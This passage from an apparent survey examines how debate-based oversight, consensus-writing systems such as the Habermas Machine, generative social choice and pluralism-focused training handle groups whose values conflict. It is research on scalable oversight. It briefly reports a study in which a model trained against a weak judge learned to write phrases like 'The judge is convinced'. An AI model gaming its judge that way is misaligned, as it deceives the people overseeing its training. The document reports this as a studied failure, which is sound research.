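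If a target is harder to reach the further it lies from a model's existing values, aligning a model with one person who has unusual values would be as hard as aligning it with a group whose values are equally unusual. Huang and colleagues' public constitution was probably an easy target, since half of its concepts were already in Anthropic's. A harder test would be to train on principles from a population whose values differ more from the model's, or from the participants who disagreed with the statements that were included.

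## Whether debate and other oversight schemes need one judge with a fixed standard

Principles chosen by the public can guide training only if somebody can tell which responses follow them. When a model knows too much for annotators to do so, developers need scalable oversight. The best-known proposal is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe as a game between two copies of a model:

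1. Both copies see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, for example by choosing the debater who "said the most useful true thing".

Training makes each copy better at winning. Once it is over, users get the answer from the second step without any debate.

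Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, because its opponent would expose a lie. Irving and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

The first example in "AI safety via debate" is a question of preference, "Where should I go on vacation?" One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge likes the sound of Bali until she learns from the first debater that her passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears every argument about both places, because each debater picks the one point that matters most. If she can rank any two destinations, two rounds are enough to find the best one, because a debater who opens with a worse place loses to an opponent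 who names a better one.

### What the theory needs from a judge

The theoretical support comes from complexity theory, which studies how much time or memory problems take to solve. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that reads a statement and returns 1 for true or 0 for false. In a debate of two statements about a question $q$, the first debater wins if

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y) = 1$$

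that is, if some argument $x$ convinces the judge whatever reply $y$ the opponent makes. Longer debates add more alternating steps. The paper proves that for any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, one can choose a fast judge so that perfect play in a debate gives the right answer. A fast judge who has to answer alone can solve far fewer problems.

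In the proof, $H$ can be one person or a group. The theorem would apply to a majority vote of a hundred named parents, for example, because the vote also turns a statement into a yes or a no. The theory requires a fixed standard, and one consistent judge is the simplest way to supply it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) similarly represents human judgement as a single oracle, a source of answers that the debaters and the judge can all consult. The developer answers the judge's queries by asking a human rater, while the debaters predict what a rater would say. If raters disagree, the debaters can at best predict the odds of each answer.

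However, the reasoning in the vacation example can fail even when a group's vote is a fixed standard. When three parents' preferences form a majority cycle, every opening answer loses, because for each one, two of the three parents prefer some other response.

Majority votes can also be inconsistent within a single debate. Irving and colleagues want a debater to be able to win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, which keeps debates short. Suppose a debater argues that a parent should check the phone because this would make the daughter safer and because her safety matters more here than her privacy. Three parents judge the argument, and each accepts the conclusion only if they accept both reasons. If one parent accepts both reasons and the other two each accept a different one, a majority accepts each reason but rejects the conclusion.

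| | Checking would make her safer | Safety matters more here | The parent should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First parent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second parent | Yes | No | No |
| Third parent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel upholds each reason by 2–1, so the debater who recommends checking wins whichever reason the opponent attacks. If the panel votes on the conclusion instead, that debater loses by 2–1. Social choice theorists call this the discursive dilemma. A single judge could uphold the reasons and reject the conclusion only by contradicting herself, but each of the three parents is consistent. A developer who replaces the judge with a panel therefore has to decide whether it votes on the reasons or the conclusion, and that choice can determine the answer.

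### Establishing facts and weighing values

The two reasons in this example are of different kinds. Whether checking the phone makes a girl safer is a question of fact, and whether safety matters more than privacy is a question of value. The argument that one debate can serve many people goes as follows:

- The question has a right answer that does not depend on who is judging.
- A wrong answer has a flaw, and the opposing debater can find it.
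- Judges recognise the flaw when a debater points it out, whatever they believed before.
- So judges who start out disagreeing reach the same verdict.

On questions of fact, the first two claims are plausible and the third can be tested by experiment. Irving and colleagues worried about the third, because people tend to judge arguments by whether the conclusions fit what they already believe. They suggested, among other remedies, taking a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges and giving extra weight to people who prove to be better at judging. These remedies treat a disagreement between two judges as a sign that at least one is mistaken.

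The first claim is disputed on questions of value. If there is no single correct way to weigh a daughter's privacy against her safety, neither a debater who recommends checking her phone nor one who recommends leaving it alone is lying. Each may still catch the other in an inconsistency or point out an overlooked consequence. But two parents can follow every argument, accept every fact and still weigh privacy and safety differently, so it doesn't follow that they will agree.

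Irving and colleagues acknowledged that it is easy to trust debate to distinguish a picture of a cat from one of a dog but doubt it on complex moral questions. They asked whether debate could move people away from "initially wrong moral sentiments", which presupposes that moral sentiments can be wrong. Some probably can, such as those a person would give up after learning their consequences. This leaves open whether a sentiment can be wrong if the person would still keep it.

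Debate about values may still work for an individual target. The judge's own ranking determines the right answer to the vacation question, and Ana's views can determine the answer to the phone question in the same way. Debate could then help her find out what she would want if she knew more. The hundred parents may have at least two such answers among them, and debate provides no way to choose one.

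Debate could still narrow the parents' disagreement. Suppose twelve of the thirty parents who want to check the phone believe that secret searches uncover dangers nothing else would, and a debate convinces them this is false. The split moves from 70–30 to 82–18, and the remaining disagreement is about values. This seems a realistic use of debate for a group, and it leaves the choice of group target to the developer.

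A debater could also say that the answer depends on values people don't share. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward debaters who admit ignorance and successfully argue that it is justified, for instance because Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. A developer could extend this to justified claims that people disagree, which would favour replies that set out both sides. But Irving and colleagues warn that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to claim that nobody can know, and claiming that people disagree could become a safe answer in the same way.

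### Experiments with known right answers

Experimenters have mostly tested debate on questions of fact, by counting how often the judge picks the right answer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argue for opposite answers before judges that were equally strong or weaker. On all nine tasks, judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Debate clearly beat having the judge answer alone only when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. These models are now several generations old, but later studies have kept the same basic design.

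*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) compared models of different strengths as debaters and judges. More capable judges found the right answer more often, while more capable debaters did about as well as weaker ones. The paper also estimates how well oversight would work in a chain of models where each oversees a slightly stronger one. When the strongest model is 400 Elo points above the first overseer, debate succeeds at every link 51.7% of the time, and less often for larger gaps.

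*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used a lighter format, in which one model proposes a solution and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. This improved the judge's labels in three of five model pairings compared with hearing the proposer alone. The gains were 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The format helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

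Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the contest between debaters with cooperation. Two models that have given different answers look for the specific premise or step on which they differ, and each may switch to the other's answer. A weaker judge then reads the discussion. Judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate.

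| Study | Questions | What made an answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | 128 from each of nine tasks, including reading, mathematics and logic | The label in the dataset |
| Engels and colleagues | Four question sets, including one built around common falsehoods | The label in the dataset |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles | Passing the tests, or matching a hidden solution |
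| Jiang and colleagues | Three sets of expert-level questions | The benchmark's answer |

In all four, a judge who chose differently from the answer key had made a mistake. The results therefore can't show whether debate helps judges who disagree for reasons other than error, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers only a hypothesis that its findings extend to areas without automatic checks. The benchmark proposed in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) has the same limit. It scores a scheme by how strongly it favours truth-telling over deception, so it has nothing to measure when neither side is deceiving anyone.

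Training with debate has the same gap. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with verifiable answers, using verdicts from one weaker model. Without an opponent, the model learned to write phrases like "The judge is convinced". When the judge was deliberately weakened, letting the first debater reply to its critic raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the ordinary judge and no reply. This is evidence that debate can make up for a judge's lack of ability, but the paper did not test what happens when two able judges disagree.

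The collaborative method is the clearest example of how a strength on factual questions can become a weakness on questions of values. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest, and their theory covers cases where at least one starts with the true answer. The discussion can then end with both advisers right, both wrong or still divided. When the advisers agree, the judge nearly always accepts their answer, so the success rate depends mainly on how often they agree on the truth and hardly at all on the judge. This is an advantage on a physics question, but on the phone question two models could agree to recommend leaving the phone alone without any of the hundred parents influencing the result.

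Agreement between models may also reflect a shift in their values. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models discussed who was to blame in a dispute. When they converged on a verdict, the values they cited in their explanations had also become more alike.

### Judges who start out disagreeing

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to studying a divided group. From an initial pool of 650 people, the researchers recruited 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each participant judged whether specific claims were true, before and after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or a single adviser that argued for a randomly assigned side. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific articles.

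| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both groups by about 7 points and left them about 2 points apart. For these claims, it was nearly target-agnostic in the performance sense across the two groups of judges. The sample was small, and debate's advantage over a single adviser was not statistically significant for sceptics. Each person judged alone, so nobody had to combine opposing verdicts into one.

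Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) combined judges' verdicts in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, and balanced the judges so that about half started with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When the researchers pooled individual answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, and when they weighted the votes by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In a separate condition, small groups discussed the debate after reading it, but their accuracy did not improve (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards).

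In panels of three copies of one language model, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, these figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. In panels where two of the three judges had started with the true belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% after forced consensus. Minority judges abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, although this reversed in panels that mixed different models and personas.

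The researchers could measure the damage on these questions because they knew the right answers. If a panel of parents voted on the phone question after a similar discussion, the votes wouldn't show whether the minority had been persuaded or had simply given in. Independent votes would at least record how the group was split.

Carro and colleagues tested juries partly because of an argument that debaters can learn to exploit a judge's systematic errors, and that a varied jury might make this harder. A developer who seats both privacy parents and checking parents has another reason for variety, since both groups have a claim to be heard. The experiment provides evidence only on the first reason, because every question had a true answer.

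Two of the same researchers had led an earlier study on questions with no right answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, started with 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions and kept the 145 on which four language models gave stable answers. The researchers then described to each model a judge whose outlook conflicted with its answer, and let the model choose a side. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge described to them. The real judge was a single model instructed to be objective. The study measured persuasiveness and could not measure accuracy.

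Arguing from a person's outlook may be right when the target is that person's values, but before a divided panel the same habit gives debaters a reason to address whichever side has the most votes. The models were also more persuasive when they defended their own earlier answer, even though another model rated their arguments for the opposite side as better written. Since both debaters in the original game are copies of one model, the side that model already favours could get the more persuasive advocate. Debate would then not be target-agnostic in the neutrality sense on questions of value, because the model's leanings would affect which group's view prevailed.

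Nobody seems to have tested debate before a panel whose members hold conflicting values. One obstacle is checking the verdicts. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) tried a jury of AI models on 60 debates but based none of its main findings on the jury's decisions, partly because there was no established truth to compare them with. A test on values would need a different standard. Researchers could recruit judges who accept the same facts but weigh them differently, record their verdicts after a short debate, and record them again after days of study and discussion. Debate would succeed if each judge's early verdict was close to their later one and the panel's early vote was close to its later vote. If only the individual verdicts were close, the fault would lie in how the panel combined them.

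### Putting a debate before a group

Running a separate debate for each judge would change the technique least. Each of the hundred parents would give a verdict based on arguments chosen for them. Showing every parent the same transcript would require only one debate, but it would suit some of them badly. A debate follows a single line of argument until its judge can decide, and the point that decides the matter for Ana may not interest a parent who fears that somebody is threatening the girl. Separate debates would also take more human time. Irving and colleagues propose training a model to predict the judge's verdicts, but here the developer would need one for each parent or type of parent. The developer would still have to combine the individual verdicts.

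A panel vote combines judges' verdicts within the debate. Suppose each judge independently finds the right answer to a factual question 70% of the time. A majority of three is right 78% of the time, and a majority of seven 87%. Now suppose 70% of parents put privacy first, and the developer draws judges from them at random. If debate changes nobody's mind, the privacy side wins before 70% of single judges, 78% of panels of three and 87% of panels of seven. Larger panels reduce errors in the first case, but in the second they reduce the share of verdicts that reflect the minority's view. A larger panel therefore helps a developer who wants majority rule and hurts one who wants verdicts to match the population's distribution of views.

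The number of judges can change the best debate strategy even when the voters and their preferences stay the same. Suppose the 23 voters whose preferences over A, B and C formed a cycle judge debates in which both debaters only state their answers, at the same time. If one randomly drawn voter judges each debate, a debater's chance of winning is the share of voters who prefer its answer. This is the game that Nash learning solves, so the best strategy is the same maximal lottery as before, which gives B 64% of the time. If all 23 vote and the majority decides, the size of each majority no longer matters, and the best strategy gives each answer a third of the time.

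One judge who predicts the group's verdict could replace the voting panel. The debaters would argue about a question such as "What share of these hundred parents would endorse this advice after hearing both sides?" This question has a right answer even if the phone question doesn't, so the argument for debate on factual questions applies again. Debaters could cite surveys and challenge each other's evidence, and the judge would not need to share anyone's values. The developer would have to specify the group target, because the share who endorse a response, the average satisfaction and the satisfaction of the worst-off subgroup are different quantities.

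This option reuses debate unchanged and looks like the most promising extension, but it needs real verdicts to check the predictions against. Without them, a judge might reward a plausible stereotype of what religious parents or fathers think. Coyne's distinction between evidence and authority also applies. An accurate prediction is good evidence of what the parents would say, but a developer who relies on it has not let them decide.

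### Coherence maximisation, one persona at a time

Some oversight schemes try to do without a judge's labels. Internal coherence maximisation looks for the set of answers that a pretrained model finds most consistent with one another. It starts with random labels for a list of items, such as "yes" or "no" for each survey question, and scores the whole set by how well the model predicts each label from the others:

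$$\sum_{i} \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \{(x_j, y_j)\}_{j \ne i}\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an item and $y_i$ its label. The algorithm changes labels one at a time and keeps every change that raises the score. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes accepts a change that lowers the score, mostly early in the search. It repeats the search from several random starting points and keeps the best set of labels.

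The method relies on a single outlook connecting the answers, so that a person's view on one issue helps predict their view on another. Pooled answers from privacy parents and checking parents would have no such outlook in common. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, therefore ran the search separately for each persona, meaning a group such as a country, a political affiliation or people who share a style of interaction. They put the answers into the prompt as examples and asked a model to respond as that group would. For comparison, they used "gold" examples, labelled with the group's real majority answer.

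| Test with Llama 3.1 70B | Examples labelled by coherence | Examples with gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions by country | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| American opinions by political affiliation | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Preferred response by interaction style | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| Free-text answers by political affiliation (score from 0 to 5) | 4.29 | 4.44 |

Both kinds of example did much better than a description of the persona alone. When Mahbub and colleagues replaced the labels with equally accurate but less consistent ones, performance on the two opinion surveys fell by about 8 points. The smallest model they tried (7 billion parameters) did worse with the method than without it on three of the four tests, so the method needs a model that already knows enough about the groups.

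This applies a technique for one outlook, unchanged, to many. It suits a developer who wants a steerable model, but it doesn't determine what a shared default should be. The scoring also treats each group as one person. If 51% of a country's respondents say yes, "yes" counts as the right answer for that country, and a method that gave the other 49% their answer would score zero on the question.

Performance also varied between groups, which is evidence against premise 3. Examples labelled by coherence greatly improved predictions for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and made predictions for Brazil worse. In the United States they helped with Democrats and Republicans but not with Independents, a group whose members hold quite different views. Mahbub and colleagues suggest that the model's training data contain too little about some populations. For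 those populations, they asked people to label the questions on which the model's inferred answers were least certain, which worked substantially better than having people label the same number of arbitrary questions.

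## Methods invented for group objectives

Researchers designed most of the techniques covered so far for a single standard and then adapted them to groups. A few methods start from a goal that only makes sense for a group: writing a statement that people who disagree will all endorse, writing a short list of statements that represents every sizeable camp, or giving an answer that covers all reasonable views. With only one person consulted, each of these would amount to writing down that person's opinion.

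### Statements that a whole group can endorse

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a system to write consensus statements on British political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. It handles each question in four steps:

1. Four or five people each write a short paragraph giving their opinion.
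2. A language model reads all the paragraphs and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model reads one person's paragraph and one candidate, and predicts how far that person would agree with it. It repeats this for every person and every candidate.
4. A welfare function, from the family that runs from the plain average to the score of the worst-off person, turns the predictions into one score per candidate. The group sees the candidate with the highest score.

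The training data came from participants' ratings of earlier candidates for quality and agreement, on seven-point scales. The researchers fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter language model on candidates with an average quality rating of at least 6. They trained the reward model to predict which of two candidates a person had agreed with more. They used no reinforcement learning, because the system picks the best of its drafts. Across training and testing, 3,211 people took part in 746 groups.

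Participants preferred the system's statements to those of the same language model with prompting alone in more than 70% of comparisons. They also preferred their favourite of the system's statements to their favourite of the other members' opinions 65% of the time, though those opinions weren't written as compromises. Members started on different sides of the question in about half of the rounds, and in 41% of these, everyone agreed at least somewhat with the same candidate statement.

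To check whether the statements reflected the particular group or just sounded sensible, Bakker and colleagues also silently left some members' opinions out of the prompt. The excluded members agreed with the resulting statement about half a point less than the others, but rated its quality about the same.

The experiment provides less evidence about how to combine people's views. Choosing the draft with the highest predicted average agreement did slightly better than showing a single unselected draft. But when the researchers switched to the worst-off member's predicted agreement, or to the product of everyone's, neither the average rating nor the lowest rating changed reliably. The groups may not have been divided enough to reveal differences between the welfare functions, since all of them will select the same draft if everybody can accept it. For the hundred parents and their three responses,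 the choice of function does change which response wins.

### The Habermas Machine

Michael Henry Tessler, Bakker and others developed this system into the Habermas Machine, described in *Science* in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. As Tessler and others explain in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the machine holds a simulated election. One model drafts candidates, for example 32. A personalised reward model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings.

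The members then rank the leading candidates themselves, write critiques of the winner, and receive revised statements that take the critiques into account. They rank the revised statements, then choose between the first winner and the top revised statement. The whole procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

The main change from the 2022 system is that an election replaces the welfare function. Tessler and colleagues made this change because adding up predicted agreement assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be compared directly with another's, and because it rewards people who exaggerate. An election uses only the order of each person's preferences, although participants could still try to influence the predictions by writing more extreme opinions than they hold.

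The voting rule is the Schulze method, which can also resolve majority cycles. It looks at chains of majority wins between two options and rates each chain by its narrowest win. Among the 23 voters whose preferences formed a cycle, A beats B with 12 votes, B beats C with 13, and C beats A with 15. The chain from B through C to A has a strength of 13, which exceeds A's 12-vote win over B, so B ranks above A. B also ranks above C, because B's direct win has a strength of 13 and the chain from C through A to B has a strength of 12, so B wins the election.

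When majority preferences don't form a cycle, the Schulze method elects the candidate that beats each of the others in a pairwise majority vote. Three like-minded members of a group of five can therefore outvote the other two on every candidate. How well the other two are protected depends on what the drafts contain and on the round of critiques. This protection seems to have worked reasonably well in the experiments. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave the minority more than proportional weight.

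The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, according to *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Participants preferred the machine's statements to human-written ones 56% of the time. They found the machine's statements clearer and better at presenting the majority's position, but not significantly different in how well they included the minority's. Groups became less divided after using the machine, but not after unmediated discussion. The results held in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to match the country's demographics.

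A preference of 56% is a modest lead, and the human mediators were not professionals. Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions* reports that the researchers picked one member of each group of six at random to write the human version. Huxley's *Habermas's Machine* reports that 439 people took part in the test against human mediators. The test shows that the machine can match an ordinary participant acting as mediator, and does so in seconds instead of minutes. Nobody outside the original team seems to have repeated the experiment.

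Most of the parts have a counterpart in ordinary training:

| Component | Counterpart when the target is one person | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the writer on highly rated statements | The imitation step | Reused |
| Reward model that also reads a person's opinion | Ordinary reward model | Modified |
| Drafting many candidates and keeping the best | Choosing the response with the highest reward | Reused |
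| Revising after critiques from several people | Self-critique in constitutional training | Modified |
| Welfare function or election over predicted preferences | None | New |

Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the Habermas Machine one at a time and found that the simulated election, which combines predicted rankings with a voting rule, contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed. The method's novelty is therefore mainly in the procedure around the models. Nash learning instead builds the election into training.

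Training still matters for predicting the votes. The machine's reward model, built on the older Chinchilla, did better than a much larger off-the-shelf model because it was trained on people's preferences on this task. It also needs only a paragraph from each person, whereas jury learning needs a record of that person's past ratings. But how well the model represents someone depends on how well it interprets their writing, and Tessler and colleagues warn that it may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. This is a reason to doubt premise 3, since the same election would then work better for some members than for others.

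### Consensus that hides disagreement

Bakker and colleagues give an example in which three people discuss speed limits. Two think the present limits are broadly right, and the third wants them lowered to save fuel and reduce pollution and deaths. The system's statement opens by calling current limits appropriate, then recommends stricter enforcement and more education about the effects of driving too fast, such as on fuel efficiency and pollution. It includes two of the third person's reasons but doesn't mention that anyone wanted lower limits.

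Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that someone could present such a statement as unanimous, or use it to justify actions the group never supported. Including each member's rating and the opinions that went into the statement would reduce this risk, but a developer who used the statement as a training principle would probably leave both out.

Other critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation. On Volpe's reading, Habermas never held that discussion should be steered towards agreement. Palomo Hernández adds that the optimisation target, the training data and the voting rule all carry assumptions about what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, accepts the statistical findings but argues that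 AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. These objections matter most when the machine replaces a conversation, and less when a developer needs one default answer and would otherwise get it from a reward model, where nobody can see or criticise the compromise.

Large groups raise separate difficulties. Tessler and colleagues expect that a system seeking endorsement from very large groups might settle on short, bland statements. They also point out that no person can easily check whether a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions includes some that nobody expressed. They suggest working upwards, starting with 100 tables of ten people, then ten clusters of ten tables, then all the clusters together.

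That would make each step easier to check, but it could disadvantage a scattered minority. Suppose 30% of 1,000 parents want to check the phone, and the organisers seat everyone at random at 100 tables of ten. On average, the parents who want to check would be a majority at about five tables and tie at ten. If each table's statement favoured its majority's view, few of the 100 statements passed to the next level would make their case. Seating parents by opinion first would avoid this, but it would lose the discussion between the two sides.

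People's time also limits deliberation in large groups, since participants have to read, write and come back for each round. *Habermolt* (2026) presents a system that addresses this by having AI representatives deliberate instead. In Coyne's terms, this moves further from authority towards evidence, because the representatives' agreement predicts what people would accept, but the people have not accepted it themselves.

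### A short list in place of one statement

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) avoids forcing agreement by producing a slate, a short list of statements that each express a complete viewpoint. Participants describe their opinions freely, and the system writes $k$ statements for $n$ people so that any like-minded group of at least $n/k$ has a claim to be represented.

They call their guarantee balanced justified representation. Let $u_i(\alpha)$ be how well statement $\alpha$ captures the view of person $i$. The slate meets the guarantee if the system can assign each person a statement $\omega(i)$ from it, with about $n/k$ people per statement, so that no coalition $S$, statement $\alpha$ and threshold $\vartheta$ satisfy

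$$|S| \ge \frac{n}{k} \quad\text{and}\quad u_i(\alpha) \ge \vartheta > u_i(\omega(i)) \ \text{ for every } i \in S$$

If a coalition is large enough to deserve a statement and all its members rate some statement "excellent", for example, then at least one of them must be assigned a statement they rate at least that highly. The guarantee applies the same threshold to everyone, so it assumes that one person's "excellent" is comparable to another's. But it never adds ratings up, so changing the numbers attached to the levels makes no difference as long as their order stays the same.

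The procedure uses a language model to answer two kinds of query. A discriminative query predicts how a given person would rate a given statement. A generative query takes a set of people and a number $r$, and returns the statement that maximises the $r$-th highest rating in the set. With $r = 1$ the statement only has to please one person, and with $r$ equal to the size of the set it has to be acceptable to everyone. The system then works in rounds:

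1. Ask for the statement that maximises the rating of the $n/k$-th most satisfied person among those remaining.
2. Add it to the slate and assign it to the $n/k$ people predicted to rate it highest.
3. Remove those people and repeat until the slate has $k$ statements.

Suppose the system makes a slate of five statements for the hundred parents, choosing only from the three responses and using the parents' satisfaction scores as ratings. Each statement covers 20 parents. Leaving the phone alone takes three places and checking it takes one, and all the parents assigned to these places rate their statement 9. Ten privacy parents and ten checking parents remain. Leaving the phone alone would give the checking parents a 2, and checking it would give the privacy parents a 1, so the last place goes to going through the phone together, which all twenty rate 6. The slate reflects the size of each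 camp and includes the compromise alongside the two positions it lies between.

If the model answers every query perfectly, the guarantee always holds. Suppose a coalition could break it with a statement that all its members rate $\vartheta$ or higher, and consider the round that first removes one of them. The whole coalition was still present, so the generative query must have returned a statement that at least $n/k$ of the remaining people rate $\vartheta$ or higher. Everyone removed in that round therefore rates that statement $\vartheta$ or higher, including the coalition's member, which contradicts the assumption.

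Real models can process only a limited number of opinions at once, and Fish and colleagues prove that in the worst case this limit can make the guarantee impossible. With 100 people and a slate of five statements, no procedure can provide the guarantee if each generative query covers at most 16 people. The proof relies on contrived populations, in which queries return unpopular statements that suit each small set of people instead of popular ones. If opinions have a more regular structure, such as positions along a few dimensions, a random sample is enough, and its size depends on the length of the slate but not on the size of the population.

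The researchers tested the method on abortion policy in August 2024. They collected detailed opinions from 100 Americans and used GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, for both kinds of query. Its predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. The model was bad at finding a like-minded subset by itself, so they grouped people with a clustering algorithm and asked it only to write a statement for each cluster. The final slate had three statements in favour of abortion rights, one against, and one that expressed discomfort but supported legal abortion in cases of hardship.

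A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two levels. As a simpler baseline, the researchers gave GPT-4o all the opinions and asked for five statements directly, and 78 people gave one of the top two ratings. Much of the success therefore comes from having five statements to match people with. The procedure had a clearer advantage on representation. The largest group that could agree on a better statement from the other slate had 5 members for the procedure's slate and 9 for the baseline's. Both are well below the 20 needed to break the guarantee, though the test considered only the ten statements on the two slates.

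This method requires no new training. The discriminative query acts as a reward model, the generative query is ordinary text generation, and the new parts are the guarantee and the algorithm that secures it. In a sequel to *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) add further guarantees and a working system called PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine). Like the sets of reward models that reproduce a population's split, a slate represents many people with a few representatives, but participants can read a slate and object to it. Fish and colleagues propose using such objections as a safeguard in high-stakes decisions. Participants would vote on one another's statements alongside the slate, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if no coalition could break the guarantee with one of those statements.

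### Training a model to cover every view

A slate gives each camp proportionate space, whereas Overton pluralism requires a single answer to include every reasonable view. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned this requirement into a score in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They asked a representative sample of 1,208 Americans how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their own views. They then clustered the ratings into opinion groups and scored each answer by the share of groups it represents above a set threshold. An answer that only advises leaving the phone alone would probably score 0.5 if the parents form two groups.

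On average, models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. Lake and colleagues had found that post-training makes a model's replies more likely to present both sides, but most groups evidently still do not recognise their own view in those replies. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that the score has a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality, which suggests that a cautious centrist answer can leave people on both sides feeling unrepresented.

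Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train models for coverage directly. Each training prompt comes with a list of reference perspectives, and the model has to list perspectives of its own and then summarise them. A small similarity model pairs the two lists one to one. The reward for a reply is

$$R = a\,\frac{\text{reference perspectives matched}}{\text{reference perspectives}} + b\,\frac{\text{distinct perspectives in the reply}}{\text{perspectives in the reply}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

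where $a$ and $b$ are weights and $R_{\text{format}}$ is a small bonus for using the right layout. Suppose the phone question has five reference perspectives and a reply lists four, two of which are rewordings of "respect her privacy". Only one of the two can claim the match, so if the rest match too, coverage is 3/5 and distinctness is 3/4. The second term discourages the model from padding its list with near-duplicates.

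The rest is standard reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the reference policy. Fu and colleagues evaluated it with a model that judges whether one text implies another, using reference perspectives for new situations:

| Model | Prompted without asking for several views | Prompted to give several views | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 19.5 | 24.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.6 | 27.2 | 46.7 |

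The larger of the two also beat GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-parameter model without this training. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, produces a range of views by using one model to summarise the outputs of several community-specific models. Fu and colleagues report a 19% relative improvement over Modular Pluralism with one small model.

This result bears on premise 2 because it shows that one number per response can express the goal of presenting a range of views, if the reward scores the whole reply as a set. The reward is new, but the optimiser stays the same. This approach would not work for matching a population's distribution of answers, because a single reply doesn't reveal how often the model gives each answer.

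The quality of the reward depends on the list of reference perspectives. Fu and colleagues took theirs from a dataset of machine-written perspectives reviewed by people, so the training rewards agreement with that list whether or not any population holds those views. Wu and Bodhwani found only four studies that tested Overton pluralism against an identified human reference, and all four treated their population as a whole instead of comparing how well a model covers the views of different countries or subgroups. Every perspective on the list also counts equally, so a model gets the same reward for including a fringe opinion as for including the one held by 70% of parents.

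Other benchmarks take their references from what people have written. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks real discussions into separate claims and measures how many a model's answer covers. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares models' outputs with individual human responses, without defining categories beforehand, to find content that the models fail to produce. Tests on the crowd-discussion benchmark also showed that models covered fewer views once the user had disclosed a belief. For example, a parent who mentions that she favours searching the phone may hear less of the case against it than one who simply asks.

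## Where to combine people's views in the training process

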